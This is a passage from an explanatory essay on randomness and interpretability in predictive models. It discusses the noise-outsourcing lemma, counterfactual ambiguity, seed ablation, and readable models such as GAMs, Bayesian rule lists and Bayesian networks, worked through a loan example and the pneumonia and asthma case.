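The loan lottery may look like a special case, because its programmer kept the random draw apart from everything else. But any stochastic system can be written as

y = f(x, u)

where x stands for all the recorded inputs together, u is a noise variable, and y now stands for the output instead of the years in a job. The function f contains no randomness of its own.

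Mathematicians call the result behind this the noise-outsourcing lemma. *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (2026) states it for a u that is independent of x and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given x, the values of f(x, u) have the same distribution as the system's outputs. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) gives a version in which u follows a bell curve, and notes that the lemma covers outputs that are continuous, discrete or a mixture of the two. Which continuous distribution u follows hardly matters, because a formula can turn random numbers from one into random numbers from another.

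If a lender's system refuses 31% of applicants with a particular x, offers 40% a small loan and offers 29% the full loan, we can construct f by marking these shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1. Refusal covers 0 to 0.31, the small loan covers 0.31 to 0.71, and the full loan covers the rest. We then draw u, and the stretch it lands in determines the decision. For a different x, the boundaries move but the procedure stays the same. When the output is a single number on a continuous scale, the stretches become infinitely thin, and f is what *Generative Modeling* (2025) calls the inverse conditional cumulative distribution function. With u = 0.9, for example, f returns the value that 90% of the outputs for that x fall below.

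The lemma establishes only that a suitable f exists. It need not be simple, and *Generalized Engression Models* points out that it need not even be continuous. If the system contains a large neural network, so does f, and writing u separately doesn't make the network easier to follow. But the formula does let an auditor check separately whether people can follow f and whether anyone knows u.

The answer to the second question depends heavily on what u is. In the lottery, u is a number that the software drew and could have stored, and a regulator can demand it from the lender. When the output is whether a borrower defaults, u stands for whatever the lender didn't record, such as an illness or a factory closure, rather than a number someone drew. *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches* describes this as variability that "remains unexplained" by the inputs. Nobody can supply this u to a regulator,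 though some of what it covers could become an ordinary input if someone measured it, as the speed did for Ashby's pendulum.

### Two rules with the same probabilities

Suppose an applicant has four years in the job and the lottery draws u = 0.40. With two missed payments, p is 0.31, so u is above p and the lender approves the loan. With three, p is 0.50, so u is below p and the lender declines. It seems natural to tell this applicant that the lender would have declined the loan if they had missed a third payment.

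That statement depends on a detail that the probabilities do not determine. Suppose a programmer had reversed the rule for three missed payments to "decline if u is above 0.50" and left the rule for two unchanged. The lender would still decline half of the applicants with three missed payments and 31% of those with two, so no statistic on approvals would change. But the lender would decline an applicant with u = 0.20 after two missed payments and approve the same applicant after three.

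| Value of u | Two missed payments | Three missed payments, original rule | Three missed payments, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Declined | Declined | Approved |
| 0.31 to 0.50 | Approved | Declined | Approved |
| Above 0.50 | Approved | Approved | Declined |

Under the original rule, the third missed payment turns an approval into a refusal for 19% of applicants and helps no one. Under the reversed rule, it hurts 50% of applicants and helps 31%. In both cases the approval rate falls by 19 percentage points, and approval statistics can show only this net effect.

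Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe this problem for medical decisions, where a doctor might ask whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. Many functions f fit the same probabilities but give different answers. With two treatments and two outcomes, the usual solution is to assume monotonicity, which in the loan example means that an extra missed payment never turns a refusal into an approval. The original rule satisfies this assumption, but the reversed rule does not. Oberst and Sontag call the assumption plausible but untestable, because nobody can treat the same patient twice with the same u.

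With more than two outcomes, their order on the line can also change which outcome another action would have given. In one of Oberst and Sontag's examples, four outcomes, A, B, C and D, have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and a different action would change these to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Suppose the outcome was B. If the line runs A, B, C, D, then u was between 0.25 and 0.50, and under the other action the same u gives C. If the line runs A, B, D, C, it gives D. The switch to C is especially odd, since the other action made C less likely and left B's probability unchanged.

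Oberst and Sontag rule out such switches with a mechanism called Gumbel-max. The software adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that this mechanism is the only one that fits if the chooser follows a Thurstone process, which gives each option a value plus some noise and takes the best. That is a reason to prefer Gumbel-max to an arbitrary ordering, but it replaces the assumption of a particular ordering with the assumption of a Thurstone process.

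A regulator who reads the lender's code can see whether the rule uses "below" or "above", and doesn't have to assume either. But a lender could publish the whole formula for p, and the refusal rate for every kind of applicant, without revealing which rule it uses. A claim that a stochastic system is transparent should therefore cover the step from u to the output as well as the probabilities. There is no code to read for the borrower's own default, so any statement about what a particular borrower would have done with one more missed payment rests on an assumption such as monotonicity.

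### Checking a person's reasoning against the model's

Søgaard's test relies on experts to judge whether they can still follow a model. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose a definition, called inference equivariance, that someone could check by comparing two results. To get the first, the model computes its output from an input, and someone translates that output into the user's terms. To get the second, someone translates the same input into the user's terms, and the user works out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user if the two results match for every possible input.

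Their 2025 definition applies to a function with a definite output. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) restates it for models that assign a probability to each output, which is the form a stochastic system needs. Under the restated definition, the user's reasoning has to arrive at the same probabilities as the model.

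Suppose two loan officers both know that an applicant with two missed payments and four years in the job has a risk of 31%. One reasons in odds, multiplying them by 2.2 for an extra missed payment and dividing them by 2.2 for eight more years in the job. The other reasons in percentage points, adding 19 for an extra missed payment and subtracting 19 for eight more years in the job.

| Missed payments | Years in the job | Model | Officer who uses odds | Officer who uses points |
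|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 12 | 17% | 17% | 12% |
| 3 | 12 | 31% | 31% | 31% |

On these four rows, the model is interpretable to the first officer but only partly interpretable to the second. This fits Barbiero and colleagues' view that interpretability is a matter of degree and depends on the user. The 2026 paper gives a similar example, in which a model assigns a high probability when exactly one of two switches is on. A student who can only add up separate effects cannot reproduce the model, but a researcher who can also use nonlinear formulas can.

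The comparison must use probabilities rather than single decisions. The lottery refuses the applicant in the first row 31% of the time, so if the lender ran it twice with fresh draws, the two decisions would agree only 57% of the time. Even an exact copy of the system would therefore fail an interpretability test based on single decisions. An officer who said "approve" for this applicant every time would match 69% of the decisions without understanding the system.

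A test that compares probabilities can't distinguish the original lottery rule from the reversed one, because reversing the rule doesn't change any probability. An officer who passes the test for one version therefore passes it for the other, even without knowing which applicants a third missed payment would help. Adding u to the inputs fixes this. The output is then definite again, and the officer has to say that u = 0.20 with three missed payments leads to a refusal under the original rule and an approval under the reversed one.

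### What inference equivariance takes for granted

The definition applies to every possible input, and for most models nobody can check them all. For a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, the full table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Barbiero and colleagues use this example and wrongly claim in both papers that the table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, a number usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. If the model is also available only through random outputs, each row takes thousands of draws, and an auditor must decide how close two sets of percentages have to be to count as equal.

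They get round this by finding a much smaller set of variables that keeps everything in the input that matters for the output. In the 2025 paper they prove that such a set must exist, and the translation into the user's terms must be sound, for a user to check equivariance in fewer steps than the full table needs. The loan model starts with two meaningful inputs, so it needs no compression. For images, they assume that such a set exists, borrowing the assumption from the theory of how networks learn. Anyone relying on the shorter check would first have to show that the assumption holds for the system in question.

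Translation can go wrong in ways that the table doesn't show. Suppose the lender's records count a payment as missed after thirty days, but an officer thinks it counts after one. The officer could fill in every row of the table correctly, then count three missed payments in a real applicant's file where the model counts two, and expect a risk of 50% instead of 31%.

The definition also assumes that we know how the user reasons. The 2026 paper describes a user by a set of possible mental models, with properties such as linearity, and assumes that somebody has already specified those properties. But an auditor can see only the officer's answers, and can't tell from four rows whether the officer reasons in odds or has memorised the table.

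Barbiero and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They wrote in 2025 that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user, which makes the bare definition very easy to satisfy. By 2026 they described a user's ability to predict outputs as "essential (but not enough)" and added three further conditions. The model should keep only the information that matters for the task, its variables should mean what the user means by them, and the user should be able to reason with its structure. These conditions bring the definition much closer to the older ideas of decomposability and simulatability, but are more specific about what to check. The definition is already useful as a negative test. If officers can't predict the probabilities in a handful of typical cases, the lender should stop calling the model transparent to them.

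### Fixing the seeds one at a time

All of this assumes that people know where the random draws happen, but in real software they can be scattered through the code. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, notes that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, so if its answers vary, the variation must have a source that an engineer can look for. The following procedure finds most of these sources.

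1. List every step in training and use that draws a random number, and give each step its own seed.
2. Fix all the seeds and run the whole process twice on the same machine. If the results differ, either the list is missing a source or the hardware is adding variation.
3. Let all the seeds vary over a set of repeated runs, and record the spread of the results.
4. Fix one seed while the others still vary, repeat the runs, and record how much the spread shrinks. Do this for each seed in turn.
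5. Reverse the exercise by varying one seed while the others stay fixed, using several different settings for the fixed ones.

Separate seeds matter because many programs use one seed for everything. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) finds that researchers often treat the starting parameters and the order of the data as one combined source, so nobody can tell which of them caused a difference. Guessing isn't reliable either, because earlier experiments on image classifiers, reviewed by Jordan (2023) in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, disagree on whether the starting weights or the order of the data matter more.

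The last two steps can give different answers because the sources overlap. *The FID Lottery* (2026) tested an image generator this way, using a standard score of how closely generated images resemble real ones. The score's standard deviation between runs was 0.34 when only the noise added during training varied, 0.29 with only the starting weights varying, and 0.22 with only the order of the data varying. When everything varied at once, it was 0.44, lower than the 0.50 or so expected if the sources were independent. Varying one source at a time would therefore have overestimated how much fixing that source reduces the variation.

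The settings of the fixed seeds can also mislead. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) describes two common designs. In one, researchers claim to study a single source of randomness but let all the sources vary, which tends to make them look about equally important. In the other, researchers hold the remaining sources at a single setting, so the result may apply only to that setting. The last step uses several settings for this reason.

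Small numbers of runs can also mislead. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results from five language models per condition. The loss had a spread of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, so these figures can't show which source of randomness matters more.

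What to record depends on the claim under test. An overall accuracy score can stay the same while individual applicants swap places, so for the lender it makes sense to record the three parameters, the risk for a fixed list of applicants, and the decision for each of them. If training runs to the minimum, the results should look like this:

| What varies | Parameters | Risk for a given applicant | Decision |
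|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | Same | Same | Same |
| Order of the old loans | Same | Same | Same |
| Random selection of old loans for training | Change | Changes | May change |
| The lottery's u | Same | Same | May change |

A change in either of the first two rows would mean that training had stopped early or that the code had a bug. For a neural network, the first three rows would normally all show changes. The table leaves out whether a borrower eventually defaults, because no one can set a seed for it.

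### Why a stored seed explains so little

If the lender stores every seed, it can rerun any training session or decision and get the same result, as long as the hardware and software also behave the same way. This helps with finding bugs and checking that a reported result is real. It also largely removes the difficulty that Roscher and colleagues noted in reproducing a trained network. But rerunning a network does not make it any easier to understand.

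A calculation can be exactly repeatable and still be hard to understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use the example of the logistic map, in which each new value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is always 0.530. Starting from 0.52, it is 0.996. Repeating the first calculation a thousand times would teach someone nothing about the second. Neural networks can be even more sensitive. Havlík cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as redrawing all of them.

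Søgaard is more hopeful about records. He says that what led a network to its final parameters is inaccessible without the training history "but not in its presence". A seed, together with the data and code, is enough to regenerate that history. But the history would be far too long to read, so regenerating it would probably help little. Søgaard himself estimates that summarising the training of a network with n parameters over m batches means summarising at least m × n² interactions, which is 10¹⁸ when n and m are both a million.

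Stein and Raidl argue that even complete access leaves the learning process opaque. Researchers who have the algorithm, settings, data and source code can represent exactly how the weights change, but they can't say roughly what will happen without running the learning process. The evidence includes experiments that drew the starting weights from the same kind of distribution with different parameters. In one comparison the test error differed by up to 12%, and in another one network learned while the other never settled. Stein and Raidl admit that whether such parameter changes count as small is debatable. The experiments also concern the method for drawing starting weights, not the choice of seed, but they still support the argument because experts with full access choose these methods largely by trial and error.

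For the loan model, the seed matters mainly in the lottery, and an auditor should also ask when the lender chose that seed. A lender that wanted to refuse an applicant with a 31% risk would have a 67% chance of getting at least one refusal by trying three seeds. It could then store a seed that gave a refusal, and every rerun would produce the same refusal.

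## Building a probabilistic model whose parts can be read

Statisticians were writing chance into readable models long before neural networks made opacity a common complaint. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided them into two cultures. Both picture nature as a black box that turns inputs x into responses y. The data modelling culture, in which he placed 98% of statisticians, fills the box with a formula of the form

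response variables = f(predictor variables, random noise, parameters)

and estimates the parameters from data. The algorithmic modelling culture leaves the inside of the box unknown and looks for any function that predicts y accurately, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

This is the formula y = f(x, u) again, with the parameters listed separately. The models people counted as readable had a random term, while a neural network from the other culture could be entirely deterministic once trained. Breiman was attacking the data modellers, but he conceded that their method's greatest advantage was that it gave a "simple and understandable picture" of how inputs relate to responses.

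Breiman objected that a readable model might still misdescribe its subject. Conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and they apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well. He once simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and the standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

A readable model can also come from outside the data modelling culture. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability. He showed Colorado's judges a large tree he had fitted to records of delays in criminal cases, with a branch for District N, which was slow. On his way out, he heard one judge tell another that he had known "those guys in District N were dragging their feet".

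### Logistic regression

The loan model becomes a stochastic data model if we assume that each borrower's default is a random event with probability p. This assumption also explains the penalty used in training, because the parameters that minimize the total penalty are the ones that make the lender's past records most probable.

Each extra missed payment multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, about 2.2, but its effect on the risk varies. For applicants with four years in the job, the formula gives:

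| Missed payments | Odds of default | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.23 | 69% |
| 5 | 4.95 | 83% |

Reading 2.2 as "2.2 times the risk" is roughly right at the top of the table but badly wrong at the bottom.

Chance also affects the parameter estimates, because the lender has records of only some borrowers. If the 0.8 had a standard error of 0.1, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.0, and the factor could plausibly be anything from 1.8 to 2.7. Breiman counted such intervals as part of the simple picture.

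The interval does not account for the possibility that the true relationship is curved. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that the best straight-line approximation to a curve can change when the mix of people changes, even if the curve stays the same. Suppose the true risks for zero to five missed payments are 5%, 15%, 25%, 30%, 32% and 33%. A lender whose applicants are spread evenly over zero, one and two missed payments would fit a line that rises by 10 percentage points per payment. A lender whose applicants have three, four or five would fit a line that rises by only 1.5 points, so neither lender could use the other's slope, even though both slopes are easy to read.

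Logistic regression becomes harder to read when the effect of one input depends on another. If the lender adds a term 0.05 × m × y, a missed payment multiplies the odds by 2.2 for someone new to the job and by 3.7 for someone with ten years in it. A loan officer can follow one such term, but a model with twenty inputs has 190 pairs that could interact. Belle and Papantonis (2021), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, count a logistic regression as simulatable only if people can understand its inputs and its designers keep interactions to a minimum.

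### One curve per variable

A generalized additive model (GAM) deals with curvature by replacing each straight line with a curve:

z = β₀ + f₁(m) + f₂(y)

Logistic regression is the special case in which f₁ and f₂ are straight lines. In a GAM for the invented lender, β₀ might be −1.4 and the curves might have these values:

| Missed payments | f₁ | Years in the job | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | Under 1 | +0.3 |
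| 1 | −0.1 | 1 to 3 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.6 | 4 to 9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.9 | 10 or more | −0.2 |
| 4 or more | +1.0 | | |

For two missed payments and four years in the job, the score is −1.4 + 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.9, which gives a risk of 29%. The first missed payment multiplies the odds by 2.2, as before, but the third multiplies them by only 1.35, a difference the straight-line model could not have shown.

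The Explainable Boosting Machine, the GAM that Nori and colleagues built, learns its curves by boosting, which means adding up many small corrections. It works on one variable at a time, in rotation:

1. Give every old borrower the same starting score and work out the error in each prediction, which is 1 − p for a borrower who defaulted and −p for one who repaid.
2. Using only m, fit a very small decision tree that sorts the borrowers into a few groups with similar errors.
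3. Add a small fraction of that tree's correction to f₁, and work out the errors again.
4. Do the same for y and f₂, then return to m, and continue for thousands of rounds.

Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01 for the best results. The model then contains thousands of trees, as a random forest might, but every tree in f₁ uses only missed payments. The sum of the trees in f₁ is therefore one column of a table, and making a prediction only requires looking up a value for each variable and adding the values. Rotating through the variables in tiny steps keeps their order from mattering and reduces the problems caused by overlapping inputs.

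The program can then look for pairs of variables that matter jointly. It ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, adds the best few to the model, and displays each as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the score for every combination of the two variables' values. In a model of deaths from pneumonia, one such map shows risk rising with age among patients without cancer but falling with age among those with it, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ.

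Bagging introduces chance by producing a separate curve for each random resample of the records. The spread of these curves at each point gives an error band, which is usually narrow where there are many records and wide where there are few. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used 100 resamples and drew bands of one standard deviation on either side. They called these "pseudo" error bars and chose the wider of two measures, because bagging tends to understate how uncertain a complex model is.

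A GAM can become unreadable in ways that a logistic regression cannot. A curve may have a hundred small bends, and the reader has to decide which are real. Each added heat map also makes it harder to read variables alone, because the effect of age, for example, is then split between the age curve and the heat maps that include age.

### Asthma and the pneumonia patients

The model with the cancer map comes from the best-known case of a readable model exposing a dangerous pattern. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the team was also testing a program that learned rules. According to the AAAS meeting abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health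 Care*, this program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The project's doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals often sent these patients directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

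The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern from the same records. The team knew several ways to remove it, but decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so have looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model also had a negative weight for asthma, but someone could find the weight and change it.

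Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a GAM and one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and has 46 inputs, from age and heart rate to findings on a chest x-ray. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has 56 terms, one for each input and one for each of ten pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

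Each term adds to or subtracts from a baseline score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to 14% if nothing else changes. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the risk further, to about 30%. The asthma term was negative, as it was in the 1990s. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

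Some invented figures show how a harmful condition can get a negative score. Suppose 1,000 patients have asthma. Of these, 900 go to intensive care, where 6% die, and 100 receive ordinary care, where 25% die. Altogether 79 die, or 7.9%, compared with about 11% of other patients. A model fitted to these records correctly gives asthma a negative score, because it describes what happened to these patients under the care they received. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of that score, they would lose the intensive care that had lowered their death rate, and their risk would be closer to 25%.

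A coefficient or curve therefore shows how the prediction differs between patients whose recorded inputs differ. A causal effect is how an outcome would change if someone intervened, for instance by withholding treatment. The two can even have opposite signs. A narrow error band does not rule this out, because the asthma pattern was really in the data and would recur across resamples.

Whether such a model needs editing depends on its use. Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer that wants to know how many of its customers will die under existing care, but that the model needs changes before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

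Deleting the asthma graph would not be enough to repair the model. In the invented example, it would set the asthma score to zero and give these patients the average risk of 11%, which is still less than half of 25%. A score of about +1 would be right, but the doctors would have to supply it, because the records contain only 100 patients in ordinary care, and those were probably the mildest cases. The doctors would also have to check the neighbouring graphs, because a patient with asthma who also has chronic lung disease would still get the deduction for lung disease.

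The graphs also made smaller problems visible. The curve for heart rate has a strange shape because 91% of patients have a recorded rate of zero and nobody has a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently, somebody had entered every normal heart rate as zero. The curve for age jumps at 67, where the error band is fairly narrow. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance or willingness to seek care. The curve also drops above age 100, but the band there is wide enough to contain a flat line, so they think the drop is probably not real.

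### A random search that ends in a short list

Breiman suspected in 2001 that data models were losing their clarity as they grew more cumbersome, and gave as an example the spread of Bayesian methods that rely on random sampling. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, used exactly such a method to produce models of a few lines. Their Bayesian Rule Lists consist of if-then rules in a fixed order, each with a probability. One list, for passengers on the *Titanic*, reads:

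- If male and adult, the probability of survival is 21% (19% to 23%).
- Otherwise, if in third class, it is 44% (38% to 51%).
- Otherwise, if in first class, it is 96% (92% to 99%).
- Otherwise, it is 88% (82% to 94%).

A reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. The 44% in the third-class rule therefore applies only to women and children, because the first rule already covers the men.

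The probabilities come from counting. With the setting Letham and colleagues used, a rule that applies to 40 past borrowers, of whom 18 defaulted, gets a probability of (18 + 1) / (40 + 2), or 45%. The range in brackets, a 95% credible interval, would run from about 30% to 60%. With a hundred times as many borrowers, it would be three percentage points wide. The interval is calculated for a fixed set of rules, so it leaves out doubt about whether they are the right rules.

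Choosing the rules is the hard part. A program first collects every condition, or short combination of conditions, that applies to enough people. It then scores possible lists by multiplying two numbers. One measures how well the list separates the outcomes. The other, called the prior, is higher for short lists with short rules, a preference the designers set before looking at the outcomes.

Suppose there are 50 candidate rules with one condition each, and the designers expect a list of about three rules. Before the data are considered, a list with one particular rule is 3/50 as probable as an empty list. For a group of n borrowers with k defaults, the measure of fit is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. If a rule splits ten borrowers into five with four defaults and five with one, the fit improves by a factor of 3.1. Multiplying this by 3/50 gives 0.18, so the empty list remains more probable. If the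 same proportions hold among forty borrowers, the fit improves by a factor of 546 and the product is 33, so the list with the rule is more probable. Adding more candidate rules lowers each one's starting probability, so a rule must improve the fit by more to be included.

There are too many possible lists to score them all, so the program searches them at random. At each step it randomly proposes moving, adding or removing a rule. It usually accepts changes that improve the score, but sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which keeps it from getting stuck. Letham and colleagues ran three such searches from random starting lists, discarded the first half of each, and checked that the three had settled on similar scores. The designers can then use a single good list or average the predictions of all the lists that the search visited, but only the single list is readable.

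Letham and colleagues mainly applied their method to predicting stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors already used a score called CHADS₂, which gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. Its makers had calibrated it on 1,733 patients, while Letham and colleagues used 12,586 patients and 4,148 possible factors. They report that the resulting list is more accurate than CHADS₂ and as easy to interpret. A doctor may need to read only one line of the list, whereas CHADS₂ requires checking all five factors and adding up the points.

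A rule list stops being readable when it gets long. The twentieth rule covers only people who match none of the first nineteen, and that is too many exclusions to keep in mind. The search is also random, so a second run may produce a different list that fits about equally well. Letham and colleagues say the *Titanic* list may be one of many.

### Three nodes worked by hand

Bayesian networks show the relationships between variables in a diagram. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it directly. Each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

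Suppose the lender believes that losing a job makes people both miss payments and default, and that missed payments have no effect of their own. The network has an arrow from job loss to missed payments and another from job loss to default, with these tables:

| | If the borrower lost a job | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a missed payment | 60% | 10% |
| Probability of default | 50% | 5% |

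One borrower in ten loses a job. If the lender sees a missed payment but doesn't know about the job, it can work out the risk of default in three steps:

1. Among 1,000 borrowers, 100 lose a job, and 60 of those miss a payment. Of the other 900, 90 miss a payment. That makes 150 in all.
2. The probability that a borrower with a missed payment has lost a job is therefore 60/150, or 40%.
3. The risk of default is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%.

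The same steps give a 7% risk of default for a borrower with no missed payment. A logistic regression on missed payments alone would have a strong positive coefficient, even though this network has no arrow from missed payments to default. If a relative paid the bill on time for a borrower who would otherwise have missed it, that borrower's risk would still be 23%.

The arrows are an assumption, however. Suppose instead that a missed payment can cause someone to lose their job, perhaps because employers check credit records, and that losing the job leads to default. We can choose the tables of this network so that every combination of the three variables is exactly as common as before. In this network, paying the bill on time would cut the borrower's risk of default from 23% to 7%. We can't tell which network is right from records of these three variables alone, however many we have, so a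 reader has to ask where the arrows came from.

Once someone has fixed the arrows, fitting can be as simple as counting how often each outcome occurs in each row of each table, if the records include every variable. Readers can see where chance enters the model, because it does so at every node. To simulate a borrower, a program draws a random number for job loss, then one for the missed payment and one for the default, using the row that applies each time.

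Belle and Papantonis classify Bayesian networks as transparent, but warn that complicated diagrams or inputs can leave them with only algorithmic transparency. The probability tables also grow quickly. If every variable is yes-or-no, a variable with three arrows pointing to it needs a table with eight rows, and one with ten arrows needs 1,024. The diagram would still fit on a page and might look simple, but most of the model's content would be in the tables.

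### Straight lines in separate neighbourhoods

All four kinds of model use one formula, list or diagram for everyone. That works poorly if a simple relationship holds for one group of people and changes abruptly for another. In *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models*, Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand (2026) fit a separate linear model around each of several points of interest, such as an insurance company's typical clients. The program learns a radius for each point, and that point's model applies only to cases within the radius. One more linear model covers all other cases.

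Neighbourhoods may overlap, and when a case falls in two of them, training penalises both models unless both predict it correctly. This discourages contradictions but doesn't rule them out. If the models disagree about a new case, Diaby and colleagues would report the ambiguity and leave the decision to the user. For a loan officer, this could be more useful than an average of the two answers, because it shows that the applicant resembles two kinds of client with different prospects.

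Randomness enters the method in two ways. First, the program learns a probability distribution for every weight and radius, then uses the averages, so the finished model is deterministic. Second, the penalty has many local minima, whereas logistic regression's has only one, so the program has to repeat the training from random starting positions. Diaby and colleagues used ten restarts for each point of interest and tried seventeen values of another quantity, for a total of 510 training runs with a three-point model.

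On artificial data built with such neighbourhoods, the mixture predicted far better than a single linear model. This shows that the method can find neighbourhoods when they exist, but it gives little evidence of how often they exist in real data.

The linear models are easy to read, but the reader also has to understand the neighbourhoods. Diaby and colleagues used ordinary geometric distance across all inputs. For the lender, this means putting missed payments and years on a common scale, then combining the differences in each. An applicant might fall just outside a neighbourhood, at a distance of 1.3, and so get a different formula. A loan officer could explain that formula to the applicant but would struggle to explain the distance that determined it.

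### Overlapping inputs, long sums and altered columns

Overlapping inputs make the separate terms of any additive model hard to interpret. Suppose the lender adds f, the number of late fees charged last year, and f equals m for nearly every borrower. Then 0.8m, 0.4m + 0.4f and 1.5m − 0.7f give almost identical predictions, and which one training produces depends on small accidents in the data. Someone reading the third formula would conclude that late fees are a good sign.

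Removing inputs may not solve this. Breiman warned that when statisticians cut fifteen inputs to four, slightly different data could easily lead to a different four, and so to a different account of which inputs matter.

This problem occurs in a second model that Caruana and colleagues built, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the four largest contributions come from counts of hospital stays: 40 ever, 19 in the last twelve months, 10 in the last six and 4 in the last three. The counts overlap, so one more stay in the last three months would raise all four, and no single graph shows its full effect.

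That model also has more than 4,000 terms, which is too many to read, so Caruana and colleagues sort them by their contribution for each patient and show the top six. For another high-risk patient, the six are all drugs that suggest aggressive cancer treatment, which a doctor would find convincing. Together they add 1.54 to the score. Caruana and colleagues say that this triples the odds, but it actually multiplies them by exp(1.54), or about 4.7. Moving from the average risk of 8.9% to this patient's 92.6% requires adding nearly 4.9 to the score, so the six graphs account for less than a third of the increase. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient, though 100 graphs are still a lot for a doctor to read.

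Unexplained transformations of the data before training can mislead people who read the model. The zeros in the heart-rate column are one example, and the graph revealed them only because the result looked so odd. Rescaling is more common and harder to notice. If the lender divides m by its standard deviation of 1.5 before training, the parameter becomes 1.2 instead of 0.8. An officer who doesn't know this would think that a missed payment multiplies the odds by 3.3.

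An input can also be the output of another model. Lin and colleagues observe that a model is linear only relative to a chosen set of inputs. If the lender replaced m with a credit bureau's secret score, the formula would be just as short, but the score that decided most applications would come from a black box.

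## Choosing between a readable model and an explained black box

Designers keep a model readable by restricting it, for example to one curve per variable or a short list of rules. They can instead train whichever model predicts best and then explain it with a separate, post hoc method. Breiman held that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors, so people who wanted accuracy usually had to use black boxes. He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

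If a readable formula misjudges many more borrowers than a black box does, a lender that uses the formula loses money and refuses people who would have repaid. If the formula is just as accurate, the lender has little reason to use a model that nobody can check.

### Accuracy on tables of data

Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh (2024), in *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box*, compared their own readable method, the sparsity-ranked lasso, with four kinds of black box on 110 data sets. The method fits a weighted sum of the inputs, their squares and the products of pairs of inputs. It penalises every nonzero parameter, but penalises squares and products more heavily, so these need stronger evidence than single inputs to enter the formula.

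They held back about a fifth of each data set for testing. For the 69 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, they measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. For the 41 with a numeric outcome, they measured R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for.

| Method | Mean AUC | Within 5% of the best (yes-or-no) | Mean R² | Within 5% of the best (numeric) |
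|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-ranked lasso | 85.9% | 78.8% | 68.2% | 61.5% |
| Random forest | 85.1% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 59.0% |
| Boosted trees | 85.3% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 46.2% |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 56.1% | 54.0% | 35.9% |
| Support vector machine | 73.3% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 35.9% |

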